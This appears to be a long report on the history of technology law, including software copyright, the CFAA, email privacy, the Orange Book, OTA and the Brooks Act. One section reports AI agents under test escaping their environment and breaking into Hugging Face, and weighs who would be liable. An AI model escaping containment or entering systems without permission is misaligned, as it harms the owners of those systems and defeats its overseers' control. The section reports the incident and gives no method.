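The dates support Blevins. By 1980, when the FCC defined enhanced services, it could already count "literally thousands" of unregulated firms selling computer services over the network. It had applied the 1971 rules in only two cases, both about carriers. Blevins thinks the second inquiry was meant to help AT&T. It followed a dispute over an AT&T terminal that IBM considered a computer, and several commissioners welcomed the final decision because it would let AT&T into new markets. He thinks the first inquiry did contribute information. MCI used the complaints that computer firms had sent to the inquiry as evidence that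 customers needed a competitor to AT&T, and the FCC later cited those complaints when it opened the market.

Blevins's argument is weaker for the years after 1980. The 1983 exemption applied to firms because they sold enhanced services, so that category affected the price of dial-up access just before the public began to use it. Blevins concedes that the rules may have reinforced the earlier reforms, but he finds it hard to separate their later effect from that of AT&T's break-up.

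Antitrust law was another cause. In 1956 the Justice Department settled cases against both AT&T and IBM. AT&T had to stay in regulated communications and license its patents widely, while IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent. Jamison (2026) notes in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* that officials were thinking about telephones and punch-card tabulators and did not foresee that computing and communications would merge, which he offers as a warning about regulators' foresight. Yet the AT&T settlement kept the country's largest telephone company out of data processing while that industry was young, which was much of what the FCC's 1971 rule on separate companies was supposed to do.

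The Justice Department sued IBM again in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, the same day it announced a new settlement with AT&T. That settlement split off AT&T's local telephone companies, which owned the lines that dial-up services needed, and barred those companies from selling information services. Blevins considers these protections stronger than the FCC's. But Congress replaced the settlement's restrictions in 1996, and Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) notes that mergers have since put much of the old AT&T back together.

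Britain offers a rough comparison. In the late 1990s British internet users paid by the minute for local calls, and a leased line of one megabit per second could cost $64,000 a year, tens of thousands of dollars more than in the United States. Oxman reports that internet providers earned over $15 billion in the United States in 1998 and $4 billion in all of Europe. The exemption from access charges can explain only part of this gap, because American households had flat-rate local calls anyway and competition had made leased lines cheaper. Europeans got the internet without the FCC's rules, though more slowly and at a higher price. The network came out of research funded by the Defense Department. American telephone rules therefore probably changed how fast the internet spread and how many firms could sell access to it, but not whether it existed.

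### Why the category outlasted its market

The FCC's 1980 definition was easy to apply to new inventions because it classed any service beyond basic transmission as enhanced, so voicemail and web access fell into the category without a new rule. The FCC had given up on describing enhanced services one by one, which would have required constant revision.

The distinction became much harder to change once Congress copied it into a statute. The FCC had revised its own categories in 1980 when the old ones stopped working, but it cannot revise an Act of Congress, and courts no longer defer to its reading of one. The Sixth Circuit also rejected the FCC's reading of the law on mobile broadband. A 1993 law makes a mobile service a common carrier if it connects to "the public switched network". The FCC wanted this phrase to cover networks that use internet addresses, but the court held that it still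 means the network that uses ten-digit telephone numbers.

The category also gained new defenders. Small computer firms once needed it as protection from the companies that owned the lines, but those companies now rely on it themselves and can afford to defend it in court.

Some commenters in the FCC's second inquiry urged it to base its test on whether a service was a monopoly, rather than on whether it processed data. In 1980 the two tests would mostly have given the same result, since the monopoly carried signals and its competitors processed them. Under the test that became law, the number of competitors makes no difference, but a regulator using the monopoly test today would have to find out how many broadband companies a household can choose from, and the result would differ from place to place.

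## Do broadly worded laws outlast laws written for one technology?

Broad wording helps a law stay useful, but it seems to have little effect on whether the law stays in force. Between 1980 and 1986 Congress passed two broadly worded computer laws and two written around the technology of the day, and all four are still in force. The broad ones affect far more of what people do now, but judges have had to decide what those laws cover, and the wording gave prosecutors room to overreach.

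Many lawyers prefer technology-neutral rules, which name the conduct or harm rather than a particular machine or technique. *Is There a There There* (2001), a paper on which courts may hear internet disputes, gives the usual reason, which is that standards written for one technology are likely to go out of date as technology changes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and thinks legislatures should rarely write new statutes for new technologies, because judges can apply the existing law on fraud, contracts and injuries. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, large companies tend to shape the rules, and agencies then find them hard to update.

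### Software under ordinary copyright

In 1974 Congress created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), partly to decide whether software needed a law of its own. CONTU's *Final Report*, published in July 1978, treated programs as a new form of writing and recommended protecting them by copyright, like books. The novelist John Hersey, a member of the commission, dissented. He argued that a finished program is part of a machine, because it controls a computer and no human reads it.

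According to HandWiki's *CONTU*, Congress sided with the majority and enacted most of the recommendations in December 1980. The changes were short. They defined "computer program" and let the owner of a copy make the further copies needed to run the program or back it up. For everything else, courts had to rely on the general rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself.

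Courts took decades to work out how copyright's distinction between ideas and expression applied to software. In 1986 one appeals court treated almost everything in a program except its basic purpose as expression, so a competitor could infringe by imitating the program's structure in a different programming language. Another court rejected this approach in 1992 and told judges to compare two programs only after setting aside anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended an eleven-year dispute by ruling that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming language owned by Oracle, in its Android phone software. The Court did not decide whether copyright covered those lines.

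The part that Congress wrote specifically for computers needed amending sooner. CONTU had proposed letting any "rightful possessor" of a program copy it to run it, but Congress changed "rightful possessor" to "owner". Most customers license software rather than own their copy, so in 1993 an appeals court held that a repair firm infringed copyright when its technician switched on a customer's computer, which loaded the operating system into memory. Congress added an exception for repairs in 1998.

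Software copyright still has a large practical effect. Commercial licences depend on it, and so do open-source licences, which use the copyright owner's rights to set conditions on sharing. But the 1980 Act may be only partly responsible, because the Copyright Office had accepted programs for registration since 1964, and courts would probably have protected them without the Act.

### A separate right for chip layouts

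Existing laws usually did not protect the layout of a chip. Patents could protect a new circuit, but arranging known circuits on silicon was rarely inventive enough to qualify, and copyright did not cover useful articles. Early bills would have made layouts a new kind of copyrighted work. According to an account from the National Academies Press, the short term and special exceptions in those bills did not fit well within copyright law, so Congress created a separate right.

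The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects a "mask work", which the statute defines as a series of related images of the three-dimensional pattern in a chip's layers (U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*). Protection lasts ten years. Competitors may copy a layout to study it and may use what they learn in their own original designs.

Few companies use the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act. JD Supra's *The War That Never Happened* cites a study that found just over 1,000 registrations between 2008 and 2012, or about 200 a year. Owners lose their rights if they don't register within two years of first selling a chip, so this count includes nearly every layout that anyone chose to protect. Software has no comparable count because copyright in a program exists without registration, but lawsuits are easier to compare. Software owners have sued one another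 regularly since the early 1980s, whereas appeals over chip layouts are rare. The best known are *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992) and *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005).

The narrow wording probably explains only a little of this difference. Congress was mainly worried about rivals who stripped a chip layer by layer, photographed each layer and made their own masks from the pictures. That became impractical as chips gained more layers and smaller features, and as each layout came to depend on a particular factory's production process. A law against copying the design of any electronic component might not have led to many more lawsuits.

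The American chip law spread abroad. Foreign chips could get American protection if their home countries protected American ones, so Japan passed a similar law in 1985 and the European Community adopted a directive in 1986. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property requires members to protect chip layouts for at least ten years and to protect programs as literary works. Both American approaches therefore became law in most of the world, although only copyright for programs matters much to companies.

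### Who is the author of a computer's output?

CONTU also considered works that people make with computers. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, concluded that the author is the person who uses the computer, and recommended no special rule for these works.

Courts still require a human author for copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and listed his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, partly because the statute ties the length of copyright to the author's life and provides for the author's heirs, which makes little sense for a machine. The judges also cited CONTU's view. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

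CONTU's reasoning, which likened computers to cameras, has held up less well than its conclusion. By that reasoning, the person who types a request into an image generator should own the picture. But in January 2025 the Copyright Office took the position that a written prompt alone does not usually give the user enough control over the result to count as authorship. Under that view, many generated images have no author. CONTU did not plan for this outcome because computers at the time did little that a person had not specified.

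### What does "without authorization" mean?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress has never defined "authorization". The 1984 version covered a few kinds of computer, mainly in government and finance. Congress extended the Act in 1986, and since 1996 it has covered nearly any machine with an internet connection.

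Dickinson uses the Act as a case study in his chapter on the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking. By contrast, Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, describes such laws as supposedly "technology neutral". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the Act names computers but no particular type of computer or method of breaking in.

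The Act's breadth made it useful early on. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the Act in 1991, although few legislators could have had such a program in mind when they passed it in 1986.

Prosecutors later extended the Act to conduct that few people would call hacking. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew, a Missouri woman involved in creating a fake MySpace profile to deceive a teenager, on the theory that breaking a website's terms of service made her access unauthorised. The judge threw out the verdict. Prosecutors also charged Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles through MIT's network. He killed himself in 2013 while awaiting trial, and a bill to narrow the Act then failed in Congress.

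The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken the Act. As Lawfare puts the rule, using an authorised account for an improper purpose is not by itself a crime. The test is whether the person was entitled to enter that part of the system. The justices did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can keep someone out, or whether a written rule is enough.

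The ruling came 35 years after the 1986 Act. Appeals courts had disagreed in the meantime, so an employee who misused a work database could be guilty of a federal crime in Georgia but not in California.

Judges have also had to apply the Act to web scraping, the automatic copying of web pages. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ, a data analysis company, to stop copying its members' public profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought hiQ had probably not broken the Act, because anyone could visit those pages without permission. In 2016 the same court had been stricter about password-protected pages, in a case about Power Ventures, which logged in to Facebook with users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke Power Ventures' access by letter even though the users had shared their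 passwords.

LinkedIn later won its case against hiQ by arguing that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement. This supports Dickinson's view that older, general law can settle many disputes about new technology.

### AI agents that log in for their users

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), she reasoned that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

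The appeal judges were less sure that the Act fitted the case. According to Stockopedia, one suggested at the hearing that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy. Another said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, avoided the question of whose permission counted by asking who had accessed Amazon's computers. Because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, he reasoned that only a person can do so. He concluded that the user had entered Amazon's site, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's.

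Courts must resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Smith worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. He limited the ruling to the evidence before him and noted that Amazon could still set terms of service for its customers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the decision in place in September.

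The decision relies heavily on where the software runs. If Perplexity moved the browser to its own data centre and showed the customer a live picture of the screen, the customer would notice little difference. But Perplexity's computers would then contact Amazon's directly, which would remove one of the main reasons for the ruling. Smith expressly left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control. Even a broadly worded law can therefore produce results that depend on technical details when judges apply it to a particular system.

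### When nobody told the agent to break in

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), federal prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. Bailey told Johnson that he would not bring a CFAA case over these incidents under the current law.

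Others think the Act could apply. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argued that after several such incidents a company can no longer plead ignorance of what its agents may do. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) cites the Morris case, in which a program did damage without further direction from its creator. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the court held that Morris had to intend the access, though not the damage, and he had designed his program to enter other people's computers.

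The Perplexity ruling would probably make one part of a case against OpenAI easier. If an agent is a tool and the person using it does the accessing, then OpenAI did the accessing when it used its own test agents. Intent would remain the problem. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

In September a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's hacking statute. The suit also relies on a state law, in effect since January, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs will still have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the hacking statute requires. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. In November California's attorney general brought his own case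 over agent breaches, invoking the much more general Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, want to close the gap with rules specifically for AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make operators and developers liable for hacking by their agents. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill would amend the CFAA, so a broad law may gain a provision written for one technology after 40 years.

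### The 180-day rule for email

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, also passed in 1986, contains a rule that technology made outdated. Under its section on stored messages, the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over an email that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For an older email, it needs only a subpoena, which investigators can issue without persuading a judge that they have probable cause to suspect a crime. The government must usually notify the customer when it uses a subpoena, but it can delay the notice.

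The distinction was reasonable when Congress drew it. Storage was expensive, and most people downloaded their mail to their own computers, so providers had little reason to keep copies. A message left on a provider's machine for six months looked abandoned. By the mid-2000s, free services offered enough space for people to keep their mail online indefinitely, but under the statute those messages still became open to subpoena after six months.

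Courts and companies fixed most of this without changing the statute's text. Federal investigators had no warrant when they obtained about 27,000 emails from the email provider of Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The ruling applied only in four states, but large email providers soon demanded warrants nationwide, and the Justice Department told Congress in 2013 that the 180-day rule no longer made sense. In Warshak's case, though, the court still allowed the emails as evidence because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.

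The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require warrants for email of any age. The bill died in the Senate, where agencies that cannot seek warrants, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, wanted an exception. Ozer notes that Congress has not meaningfully updated the Act since 1986, and that California passed its own stronger law to fill some of the gaps. The 180-day rule therefore remains law but has almost no practical effect.

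The same Act's ban on interception has aged better. It covers electronic communications, which Congress defined as nearly any transfer of signs, images, sounds or data. Website visitors now use the ban to sue companies, including hospitals whose sites sent information to Meta, over tracking software that did not exist in 1986. Comparing these two parts of the Act gives better evidence for broad drafting than comparing software with chips, because the same legislators wrote both parts at the same time and on similar subjects.

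### Why the Defense Department dropped the Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for judging whether a computer was secure enough for sensitive data. People called the document the Orange Book because of its cover. It had seven ratings, from D for systems that met no higher standard to A1 for systems whose designers had verified the design with formal mathematical methods. The C2 rating required individual logins and a record of what each user did. From B1 upward, the computer had to stop people from reading a file above their security clearance, even if the file's owner wanted to share it.

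The criteria named no manufacturer or type of machine, so their wording was fairly neutral. But they suited a single computer shared by many people, and they dealt mostly with keeping secrets. They were less useful for a bank, which might care more about unauthorised changes to its accounts, or for an office with hundreds of linked personal computers. The department's security centre published a separate interpretation for networks in 1987.

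Evaluations were also too slow for the market. Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating in 1995, when Microsoft was already selling its successor. The rating applied only to a computer with no network connection. Few companies attempted the highest ratings. In 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled a system it had designed for A1, partly because too few customers wanted it.

European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so a manufacturer might need several evaluations for one product. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and several European countries combined their schemes into the Common Criteria, which lets buyers specify the protection they need for a particular kind of product. The Defense Department formally cancelled the Orange Book in 2002, but some of its ideas survived. An early Common Criteria profile copied much of C2, and Android phones use mandatory access controls that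 an app cannot switch off.

### How far is the belief true?

The Orange Book was no more out of date than the 180-day email rule, but the Defense Department could cancel it with a directive, while changing the email rule requires an Act of Congress. That difference probably explains better than their wording why only the email rule survived. Congress rarely repeals laws, as Ragusa and Birkhead found, and a bill to amend one can fail even when nobody in the House votes against it.

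Broadly worded laws mostly do outlast laws written for one technology, if lasting means still having a practical effect. The general terms of copyright, unauthorised access and interception laws still apply to products that their drafters could not have described. This evidence is limited because it comes from a few prominent laws, and the broad and narrow laws in each pair differ in more than wording. Hardware thresholds also support this conclusion, since officials had to keep rewriting them.

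Broadly worded laws leave judges to make much of the policy, often years after people needed to know the answer. A company writing a compatible program in 1987, or an employee using a work database in 2015, could not be sure what the law allowed. Narrow rules are easier to follow while the technology they cover is still in use. An investigator in 1987 could tell whether an email was 180 days old, and a chip maker could tell whether it had registered a layout in time.

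Broad wording also does not protect a law from assumptions its drafters did not notice. The Orange Book named no particular machine but suited only some machines, and Congress wrote "intentionally accesses" when every intruder was a person or a program doing what a person had designed it to do. Drafters can remove "tape" or "mainframe" from a bill fairly easily, but they will find it much harder to spot an assumption that has always been true.

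## Which early efforts disappeared, and did they leave anything behind?

Several ambitious early efforts ended within about thirty years. The American ones included a plan to help workers through automation, central control of federal computer purchases, Congress's technology advisers and NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. Those elsewhere included Swedish permits, British registration in its original form and Brazil's protected computer market. Most left something behind, often a side activity that outlived the main purpose.

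### The commission on automation

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed automation. In 1964, 35 intellectuals and activists told President Johnson that machines would soon produce enough to support everyone, and called for a guaranteed income. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), Johnson proposed a commission to make sure that technical progress did not impose "too great a hardship on individual workers". Congress created it that August. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, the economist Robert Solow and, from 1965, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

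The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress could only give advice. Its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, rejected the idea that machines were causing mass unemployment. Output per hour had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% a year over the previous four decades, but the commission thought demand could keep up if the government managed taxes and spending well. In its view, technology largely determined who lost a job, while demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

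Its proposals were still radical. The government would become an employer of last resort, offering useful public work to people who could not find other jobs. Families would have a guaranteed minimum income, and everyone could have 14 years of free public education. A national computer system would match workers with vacancies.

By the time the report came out in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that unemployment later reached 3.4% and that public debate shifted to Vietnam and civil rights. The commission insisted that the recovery had not changed its recommendations. But its analysis made them harder to argue for, because a government that could create jobs by cutting taxes had a less obvious need for a guaranteed income.

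*Chasing policies, chasing jobs, chasing automation* (Holmes, 2024) reviews a history by Jerry Prout. Prout thinks the commission also failed to secure a permanent way for the government to forecast how technology would affect jobs, which reformers had wanted since the 1920s. The commission's report favoured a national body to monitor social change, but its members disagreed about how far to go. Five wanted national economic planning, while Philip Sporn thought even the monitoring body would deny "the essence of a free society".

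The minimum income came closest to adoption. Johnson appointed a second commission in 1968, and its report of November 1969 proposed a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level (*Heineman Commission Proposal*). President Nixon had already announced a similar plan that August, which offered $500 a year for each adult and $300 for each child, or $1,600 for a couple with two children. Zelleke attributes Nixon's plan partly to the commission's work (*Fifty Years Later, Reflecting on the Defeat of Nixon's Family Assistance Plan*). The House passed it but the Senate did not, and in 1972 Congress guaranteed a minimum income only to people who were old, blind or disabled.

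The 1966 report had also recommended studying a fund to protect workers' pensions. Congress created federal pension insurance in 1974, but the report probably contributed little to that decision. The carmaker Studebaker had closed its Indiana plant in 1963 and left thousands of workers without the pensions they expected, which gave Congress a more vivid reason to act.

Similar ideas have come back with AI. In August 2026 three members of Congress introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies, at a rate that rises with unemployment, and spend the money on public jobs (Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026)). The sponsors may not have taken the idea of public jobs from the 1966 report, since the New Deal is a much better-known precedent.

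### What German works councils got instead

West Germany gave employees a narrower power that they could use immediately. The Works Constitution Act of 1972 requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

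In 1975 the Federal Labour Court held that the rule covers any device capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends. This brought in most workplace software, because ordinary programs record who did what and when. Suppose a call centre buys an AI tool that summarises customers' calls. If the tool logs how long each employee spends on a call, the employer must negotiate with the works council, which might accept the tool on condition that managers never use the logs to discipline anyone.

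The Act is still in force, and parliament added rules on AI in 2021. Normally a works council must show that it needs an outside expert before the employer has to pay for one, but the law now presumes that need when the council has to assess an AI system. The council's rights still have limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see the data those accounts held.

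The rule also does not apply in most German workplaces, because fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a works council, although those that do tend to be large. It deals with surveillance, whereas the American commission was mainly concerned with lost jobs. A works council can negotiate compensation for people replaced by a machine, but it cannot use this rule to forbid the replacement.

### Central buying of federal computers

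The Brooks Act of 1965 was meant to stop federal agencies from wasting money on computers and to open the market to IBM's competitors. GAO, Congress's audit office, had issued more than 100 critical reports in six years. In one, it applied data on 16 common types of system to 523 government installations and estimated that buying computers instead of renting them could save $148 million over five years. The Senate report on the bill put IBM's market share at 75%, but *The Brooks Act, Is It Relevant Today?* (Willis, 1994) gives figures of 75% in 1956 and 65% by 1965.

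Under the Act, the Bureau of the Budget set policy, the General Services Administration (GSA) controlled purchases, and the National Bureau of Standards developed technical standards. A special fund let GSA buy in bulk and spread purchases over more than one budget year.

Congress expected computers to keep getting bigger, with most agencies connecting to a few large machines through terminals. This was reasonable in 1965, when large machines still gave the best value. But cheap small computers proved the forecast wrong, and GSA ended up reviewing a huge variety of purchases. GAO's *FEA Procurement of Automatic Data Processing Services* (1976) warned that agencies could get around the Act by acquiring computers through service contracts. In 1981, Congress exempted many military and intelligence systems.

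GSA could delegate smaller purchases to the agencies. By 1993, they needed its permission only for contracts above $2.5 million, or above $250,000 without competition. Even so, GSA published more than 15 handbooks to explain 16 pages of buying rules. In FCW's *Clinger-Cohen and the end of the Brooks Act* (2016), a former GSA official said that industry liked the Brooks Act but agencies did not, because they had to ask GSA's permission.

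In 1994 Senator William Cohen published *Computer Chaos*, a report on failed federal computer projects. It argued that weak oversight and slow purchasing had given taxpayers poor value for $200 billion of spending over a decade, according to Nextgov's *The Long Road to Acquisition Reform* (2009). In 1995 GAO told Congress that GSA had suspended buying authority for $6.8 billion of new systems. This evidence could support either side, because it showed that projects were going wrong and that a central reviewer could stop them. Congress repealed the Act in February 1996, effective that August, and made agencies responsible for their own purchases.

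The repeal did not solve the problem. Almost two decades later, Cohen was disappointed with how little agencies had done with their new powers, and in 2014 Congress passed another law to strengthen the agencies' chief information officers. Federal computer projects therefore failed both with and without a central buyer, which suggests the Brooks Act was not the main cause.

The Act's most lasting contribution was its standards work, which had been a secondary part of the law. The Bureau of Standards used its authority under the Act to adopt the Data Encryption Standard, and its successor, NIST, still sets security standards for federal computers. Central buying has also partly returned. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to shift purchases of common goods and services to GSA, and that August GSA arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT for a year at $1 each. GSA already ran shared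 contracts, so this return owes more to the agency's continued existence than to the Act.

### Congress's technology office

In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to tell members how new technologies might affect the country. It was the closest thing to the forecasting body that the automation commission had wanted, though it served only Congress and covered subjects from energy to medicine. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose its studies. Outside experts and interested groups advised on each study, and the reports usually set out options without recommending one.

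OTA produced about 750 reports. One, published in 1986, found that federal agencies' computer matching of personal records had nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. Congress passed its law on matching in 1988. The report gave the law's supporters useful evidence, but matching was already controversial, so Congress might well have acted without it.

The Republicans who took control of Congress in 1995 had promised to cut Congress's own budget first. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year and had few defenders among voters. Critics also complained that its studies often took more than a year and arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller version of the office, but the final spending bill did not fund it, and OTA closed that September.

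Congress never repealed the 1972 statute that created OTA, so the office still exists in law but has no staff or money. Congress could reopen it through an ordinary spending bill. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the money. GAO set up a larger science and technology team the same year and now does some of OTA's former work.

OTA's model had more success abroad. The European Parliament started a technology assessment office in 1987, Britain's Parliament in 1989 and the German Bundestag in 1990, all influenced by OTA. All three offices still operate in some form.

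### Brazil's protected computer market

Brazil's military government wanted the country to design its own computers instead of depending on IBM and other foreign firms. In the mid-1970s it began using import controls to keep foreign companies out of the market for minicomputers, and later for personal computers. Foreign firms could still sell mainframes. In October 1984 Brazil wrote this "market reserve" into law for eight years.

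Brazilian companies grew quickly behind these barriers, often by copying foreign designs, but their computers were expensive. Comparisons from the 1980s commonly put Brazilian personal computers at two to three times the American price, although the ratio varied with the exchange rate and the machines compared. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein later adjusted prices for performance and found that Brazilian machines improved rapidly but did not catch up with the best value available abroad. If the price of a given amount of computing falls by a fifth each year, a buyer who pays double is paying the price from about three years earlier. Many Brazilians bought smuggled machines instead.

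The United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil in 1985. Two years later it threatened tariffs on about $100 million of Brazilian goods after Brazil refused to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system there. Brazil soon passed a law protecting foreign software, and the tariffs never took effect.

Domestic politics mattered more. Fernando Collor, who became president in 1990, wanted to open the economy, and manufacturers and other business users were tired of paying high prices for old technology. A 1991 law confirmed that the reserve would expire in October 1992, when the eight years were up. It also offered tax breaks to companies that made computers and paid for research in Brazil. Brazil still has a version of these incentives, which it revised after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

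The reserve also trained engineers and helped Brazilian firms become good at building banking systems. But high inflation gave the banks their own reason to invest in them, since a payment lost value every day it took to clear. Most of the computer makers did not survive foreign competition as independent designers, so the policy failed in its main aim.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

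Private groups also tried to influence the use of computers. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started a mailing list about the risk of nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Computer People for Peace, which had pressed Congress for limits on data collection, had influenced some of CPSR's members. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces CPSR's history through its archives and interviews with leading members.

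CPSR worked mainly by explaining to the public what computers could not do. It argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for President Reagan's planned missile shield, because nobody could test such a system under realistic conditions. In 1984 three of its leaders also opposed using AI for decisions with potentially devastating consequences, since the systems might act inappropriately in situations their designers had not expected.

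CPSR later turned to privacy. In a 1988 report, it criticised plans for the FBI's national crime database, and the FBI dropped a proposal to track people's movements, even when they had not been charged with any crime. By CPSR's account, its report received public credit for the decision.

Membership in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) peaked at about 3,100 in 1988–89, then fell to 2,100 by 1991. The end of the Cold War had removed the founders' most urgent cause, and foundation grants had run out. In 1990 the newly formed Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. The money probably saved CPSR from collapse but deepened a disagreement about the organization's purpose. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist and long-standing member, complained that lawyers were producing most of this work and that it had little to do with his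 own expertise. CPSR kept going with fewer and fewer members until 2013.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the plaintiffs in the 2026 case over the SAVE citizenship-checking system, grew out of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Marc Rotenberg ran CPSR's Washington office, and in 1994 CPSR and the Fund for Constitutional Government launched EPIC with him in charge. CPSR also started a long-running annual conference on computers, freedom and privacy, and organised the first meeting of Privacy International with a $5,000 grant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was an ally of CPSR but had separate founders.

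EPIC might have been founded anyway, because Rotenberg was already an effective lobbyist and demand for such work was growing. But CPSR gave him an office and several years of experience before he needed his own organisation. The best-known groups that grew out of CPSR worked on privacy, which its newsletter editors had added in the mid-1980s partly for variety, and left the founders' campaign against unreliable military computers to others.

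## What separates the interventions that lasted from those that faded?

The table below compares sixteen early measures. All four that required an official's approval for every new file, purchase or sale have ended. The four that never had an agency to run them are all still law, though one has almost no effect. Political scientists have several explanations for why policies last, and each fits some of these cases but not others.

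### Sixteen measures side by side

The columns from "In force" to "Made a difference" apply the four tests of a lasting effect. A measure counts as ended if a later statute replaced it, so Hesse's 1970 Act gets "No" on the first two tests, although the commissioner's office it created still exists. The FCC's distinction between basic and enhanced services counts as partly in force because Congress kept it under new names.

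The remaining columns describe features that might explain the results. A standing body is an agency or committee that enforced or updated the measure. Organised backers are firms or groups that gained from it and could lobby for it. Foreign pressure means treaties, trade rules or other governments helped or hindered the measure. Burden is the work it made for officials and the people it covered. A technical number is a figure tied to the technology of the day, such as a computer's speed or the length of an encryption key. Attention is how much the public and politicians cared about the measure for most of its life.

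| Measure | In force | Still works | Copied | Made a difference | Standing body | Organised backers | Foreign pressure | Burden | Technical number | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central computer buying (US), 1965 | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Partly | None | High | No | Low |
| Data Protection Act (Hesse), 1970 | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | For | Low | No | Low |
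| Office of Technology Assessment (US), 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | None | Low | No | Low |
| File permits (Sweden), 1973 | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Against | High | No | Low |
| Privacy Act (US), 1974 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Likely | No | Partly | None | Medium | No | Mixed |
| Reasons for refusing credit (US), 1976 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Likely | Yes | No | None | Low | No | Low |
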